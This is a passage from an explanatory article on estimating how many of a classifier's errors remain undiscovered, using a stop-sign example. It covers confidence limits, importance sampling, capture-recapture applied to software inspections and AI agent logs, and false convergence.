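The missed share is therefore below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives nearly the same answer. If one of the 30 falls outside, the upper limit rises to 15%, and if two do, it rises to about 20%.

Most of the effort goes into finding the errors. In the stop-sign example, only 180 of 10,000 random photos (1.8%) are errors from the region, so finding 30 of them takes about 1,670 labels.

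| New errors, all inside the limits | Upper limit on the missed share | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 560 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,670 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 3,330 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 16,700 |

Showing that limits are too narrow takes far fewer labels. If 48 of the region's 180 errors occur at night, nearly three quarters of new errors will fall outside "snow at night". Finding three errors takes only about 170 labels, and the chance that all three fall inside those limits is about 2%.

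The calculation assumes that the evaluator draws the errors at random and has not used them to choose the limits. The 20 known misses meet neither condition. If applied to them, the formula would put the missed share for "snow at night" below 14%, when it is 73%. New errors must also be independent, so thirty misses from a single snowstorm provide much less evidence than thirty independent ones.

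Sorting the errors is difficult because the evaluator has to do it without using the proposed limits. The 1,670 photos would contain about 83 misses, and 53 of those would have nothing to do with snow. If "of the same sort" means "has snow on the sign", then the limits "snow on the sign" will pass every time. A suspected cause can supply a separate rule, such as counting an error only if uncovering the edge of the sign corrects it. If the rule recognises only half of the errors that lie outside the limits, finding 30 out of 30 errors inside them is compatible with a missed share of 17%.

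The missed share is also the fraction of errors outside the limits, which can differ from the fraction of inputs outside them. Suppose the limits contain 200 of the 300 snowy photos and 162 of the 180 misses. The other 100 photos show only light snow, so the classifier misses only 18 of them. The missed share is then 10%, although the limits leave out a third of the region.

Descriptions that are too broad pass this test, because "winter" covers every error that "snow" does. To rule them out, the evaluator still has to compare error rates in the photos that each broader description adds.

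### Labelling where errors are likely

Makers of computer memory face the same problem with rarer failures. Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HOLMES*, estimate how often random variations in manufacturing make a memory circuit too slow. Their oracle is a simulator that takes about five seconds per run. They estimate that random sampling needs roughly 100 divided by the failure probability in simulations to reach 90% accuracy with 90% confidence. If the failure affects one circuit in 100,000, that is about ten million simulations.

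The usual way to reduce this cost is importance sampling, which tests more inputs from the areas where failures are likely and then gives each failure a weight to correct for the uneven sampling:

weight = natural probability of the input / probability of drawing it in the sample

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failures found / number of inputs tested

In the stop sign example, suppose the 1,000 winter photos include all 300 snowy ones. About 18% of winter photos are then errors from the region, so finding 30 errors takes about 170 labels instead of 1,670. But an evaluator who labels only winter photos will miss errors from other times of year. So the evaluator labels 200 winter photos and 200 from the rest of the year, and finds 36 errors of this sort in winter and one in June, on a sign covered in hail.

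Winter photos make up 10% of the data but 50% of the sample, so each has a weight of 0.2 (10/50), and each of the other photos has a weight of 1.8 (90/50). The weighted total of errors is 36 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8 = 9, which gives a failure rate of 9/400, or 2.25%. The June error accounts for 1.8 of the 9, so an estimated 20% of errors lie outside winter. Without the weights, that estimate would have been 1 in 37, or 2.7%.

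A single error with a large weight can greatly change the estimate. HOLMES limits this by drawing part of every sample from the natural distribution. If half of the sample comes from that distribution, no input can have a weight above 2.

The evaluator saves labels mostly when estimating how common the failures are, and saves far fewer when trying to establish that few of them lie outside the limits. If none of the 200 photos from outside winter had been an error of this sort, the true rate there could still have been as high as 1.5%. That is about 134 errors among 9,000 photos, compared with 180 in winter, so as many as 43% of the errors could have been missed. Reducing this to 10% would take about 1,350 labels outside winter, which would remove nearly all of the saving. The evaluator can manage with fewer labels only by knowing something about where the remaining errors might be, such as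 in photos taken just after a storm.

### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many errors both have missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. For errors, the formula is:

estimated total = errors found by the first search × errors found by the second / errors found by both

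Suppose two people search the 10,000 photos for errors from the snow region. The first finds 40 and the second finds 30, including 12 that the first also found. The second person therefore found 12 of the first person's 40, or 30%. If the second person also found 30% of all the errors, there are about 100 in total. The two people have found 58 different errors, so about 42 would remain.

The true total is 180. The estimate is too low because both people spent more time on night photos:

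| Errors | True number | First search | Second search | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 48 | 24 | 22 | 11 | 48 |
| Day | 132 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 128 |
| All | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

Two unrelated searches of these sizes would have shared about seven errors. Both searches favored night photos, which raised the overlap to 12 and made them look more thorough than they were. A standard 95% interval for the total, corrected for small numbers, runs from about 65 to 129 and excludes the true value.

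Estimating night and day separately gives 176, very close to the truth. Vander Wiel and Votta recommended this in 1993 for faults that are not equally easy to find (Geer 2015, *The Undiscovered*). They added that each group must be large enough for more than one person to find some of the same faults. The daytime group barely meets this condition, because it has only one shared error. With two, the daytime estimate would have been 64 instead of 128. The evaluator must also realise that time of day matters, which is hard when most of the known errors come from the night.

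Only one of the two searches needs to have the same chance of finding each error. If the second search does, it will find the same fraction of the first person's errors as of all errors, however lopsided the first search was. A random sample meets this condition. The test of proposed limits uses the same logic, with the limits in place of the first search. It requires a lot of labelling, but it doesn't depend on two people's habits being unrelated.

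The estimate can also be too high. If one person searches only night drives and the other only day drives, they will find almost none of the same errors. False matches also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compared a text search with a complete index of which statements use which others in a very long computer-checked proof. Only 81.8% of the uses the text search reported were real, and the formula gave 1.22 times the true total. The text search found only 16.1% of the real uses, but this did not affect the result because the formula corrects for missing items, though not for false ones. Wrong labels would inflate an estimate of a classifier's errors in the same way.

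### Capture-recapture on software and AI systems

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to decide whether to inspect a document again. Each inspector's list of defects serves as one catch. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several versions of the method on documents that set out what a program should do. They knew how many defects the documents contained, so they could check the estimates, which tended to be too low. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows for some defects being easier to find than others.

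*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because software inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. An underestimate can still be useful for deciding whether to inspect again, since that decision needs only a rough figure. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) found that a version allowing for inspectors of different ability led to better decisions than never repeating an inspection. But an evaluator who wants to know how much of a failure region is missing needs a fairly accurate estimate.

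*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the method to AI agents, whose logs often lose records. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions on a test system and interrupted the programs that delivered two kinds of log. The final state of the system served as a third record and showed about 60% of the agents' actions.

When Theodoro combined the logs with the final state, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. With the two logs alone, the interval contained it in only 10. The same interruptions affected both logs, so both tended to be missing the same actions, much as two people who both prefer night photos tend to miss the same daytime errors. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, many of them probably due to the laptop that ran the tests. Counting all 23 runs as failures lowers the success rate from 97%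 to 90%.

In Theodoro's simulations, about 95% of the intervals contained the true number when the logs were equally likely to lose any action. Only 19% did when the logs were about a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. The intervals were hardly any wider, so the output did not reveal the problem. Theodoro concludes that people should judge the method's assumptions from the design of the logs, not from the estimate. For the stop signs, this means asking how each search found its errors. Complaints from drivers and a search for photos similar to known errors are more likely to miss different errors than two similarity searches are.

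Repeating a search with the same AI model is a particularly poor way to get a second catch. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) measured how often language models found the security flaws that Snyk's own scanner had reported. One model averaged 100% on SQL injection, a way of attacking databases, and 0% on cross-site request forgery, a way of misusing someone's login. Each of the model's runs therefore found all the reported flaws of the first kind and none of the second, so an estimate from the overlap between runs would leave out the second kind entirely.

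### Estimates that settle on the wrong answer

Stopping when further searching no longer changes the estimate can be a mistake, as Xing and colleagues show. The methods they compared update their estimate of the failure rate after each batch of simulations and stop when the last few estimates are close together.

On a circuit with 864 varying quantities, an earlier method, MNIS, met this rule with an estimate of 0.56%. Random sampling gave 0.74%, so MNIS was 24.5% too low. On a circuit with 756 quantities, another method, OPT, settled at about 0.001% against a reference of 0.88%, an error of 99.9%. Xing and colleagues call this false convergence. Each method kept sampling around the wrong place, away from where failures were most common. New samples resembled the old ones, so the estimates settled on a wrong value.

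Random error in the reference figure is unlikely to explain the error of MNIS. The 61,000 random simulations of that circuit contained about 450 failures, so the reference is accurate to within about 9%. HOLMES came within 0.1% of the reference, which is not precise enough to confirm so close a match, and stayed within 5.9% on all five circuits. But HOLMES stops by the same kind of rule as MNIS, so the stability of its estimate is no better as evidence. We know HOLMES was right only because its results were compared with random sampling.

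An evaluator who stops when new errors look familiar relies on a similar rule. Suppose the evaluator keeps searching for photos similar to the known misses, and this search reaches only night photos. It will find all 48 misses on snowy signs at night. Each will look familiar because the search is limited to night photos, even though the region also contains 132 daytime misses that remain unseen.

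A round of review can also turn up no new problems by chance. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes an audit that found three new problems in its second round, none in its third, and two more in its fourth. Stopping after the third round would have missed the last two.

Decisions to stop testing often lack a firm basis. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much testing was enough, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

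Familiar errors are good evidence of how far a failure extends if the evaluator draws them at random. If thirty randomly drawn errors all fall inside the proposed limits, they support those limits. If every kind of error in a random sample appears several times, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next error will be of a new kind is low. The evaluator should therefore keep the random errors separate from those found by following up on earlier ones, and base the decision to stop on the random ones.

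### Inputs outside the sampled population

The estimated missing mass and the test of proposed limits both cover only the population that the sample comes from. If all the photos come from the United States, an upper limit of 10% on the missed share gives no information about Mexican stop signs, which read "ALTO". Weighting the photos can correct for a different mix of familiar inputs, such as more snow, but it can't account for "ALTO" signs because the sample contains none.

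Capture-recapture has the same limit, because it counts only the errors that the searches could have found. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a language model searched Pillow, an image-processing library, for security flaws in ten identical runs. The runs produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. The estimated total was 302, which suggests that the runs had found about 80% of what they could find. But this version of Pillow had 21 vulnerabilities that people later disclosed and fixed, and an earlier filtering step had passed only five of them to the model. More runs could not have found the other 16, so the paper treats 302 as the number of findings within the method's reach, not the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow.

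A stable estimate is even weaker, because it may not cover even the whole sampled population. HOLMES assumes that one failure region dominates, so it could converge on that region and miss a distant one.

An evaluator can at least check how common the absent inputs are, and doesn't need an oracle's labels to do so if those inputs are easy to recognise. If 2% of the signs on a new route read "ALTO", the classifier's mistakes on them could affect between 0% and 2% of all signs there. The evaluator needs labelled photos of the "ALTO" signs to narrow that range.
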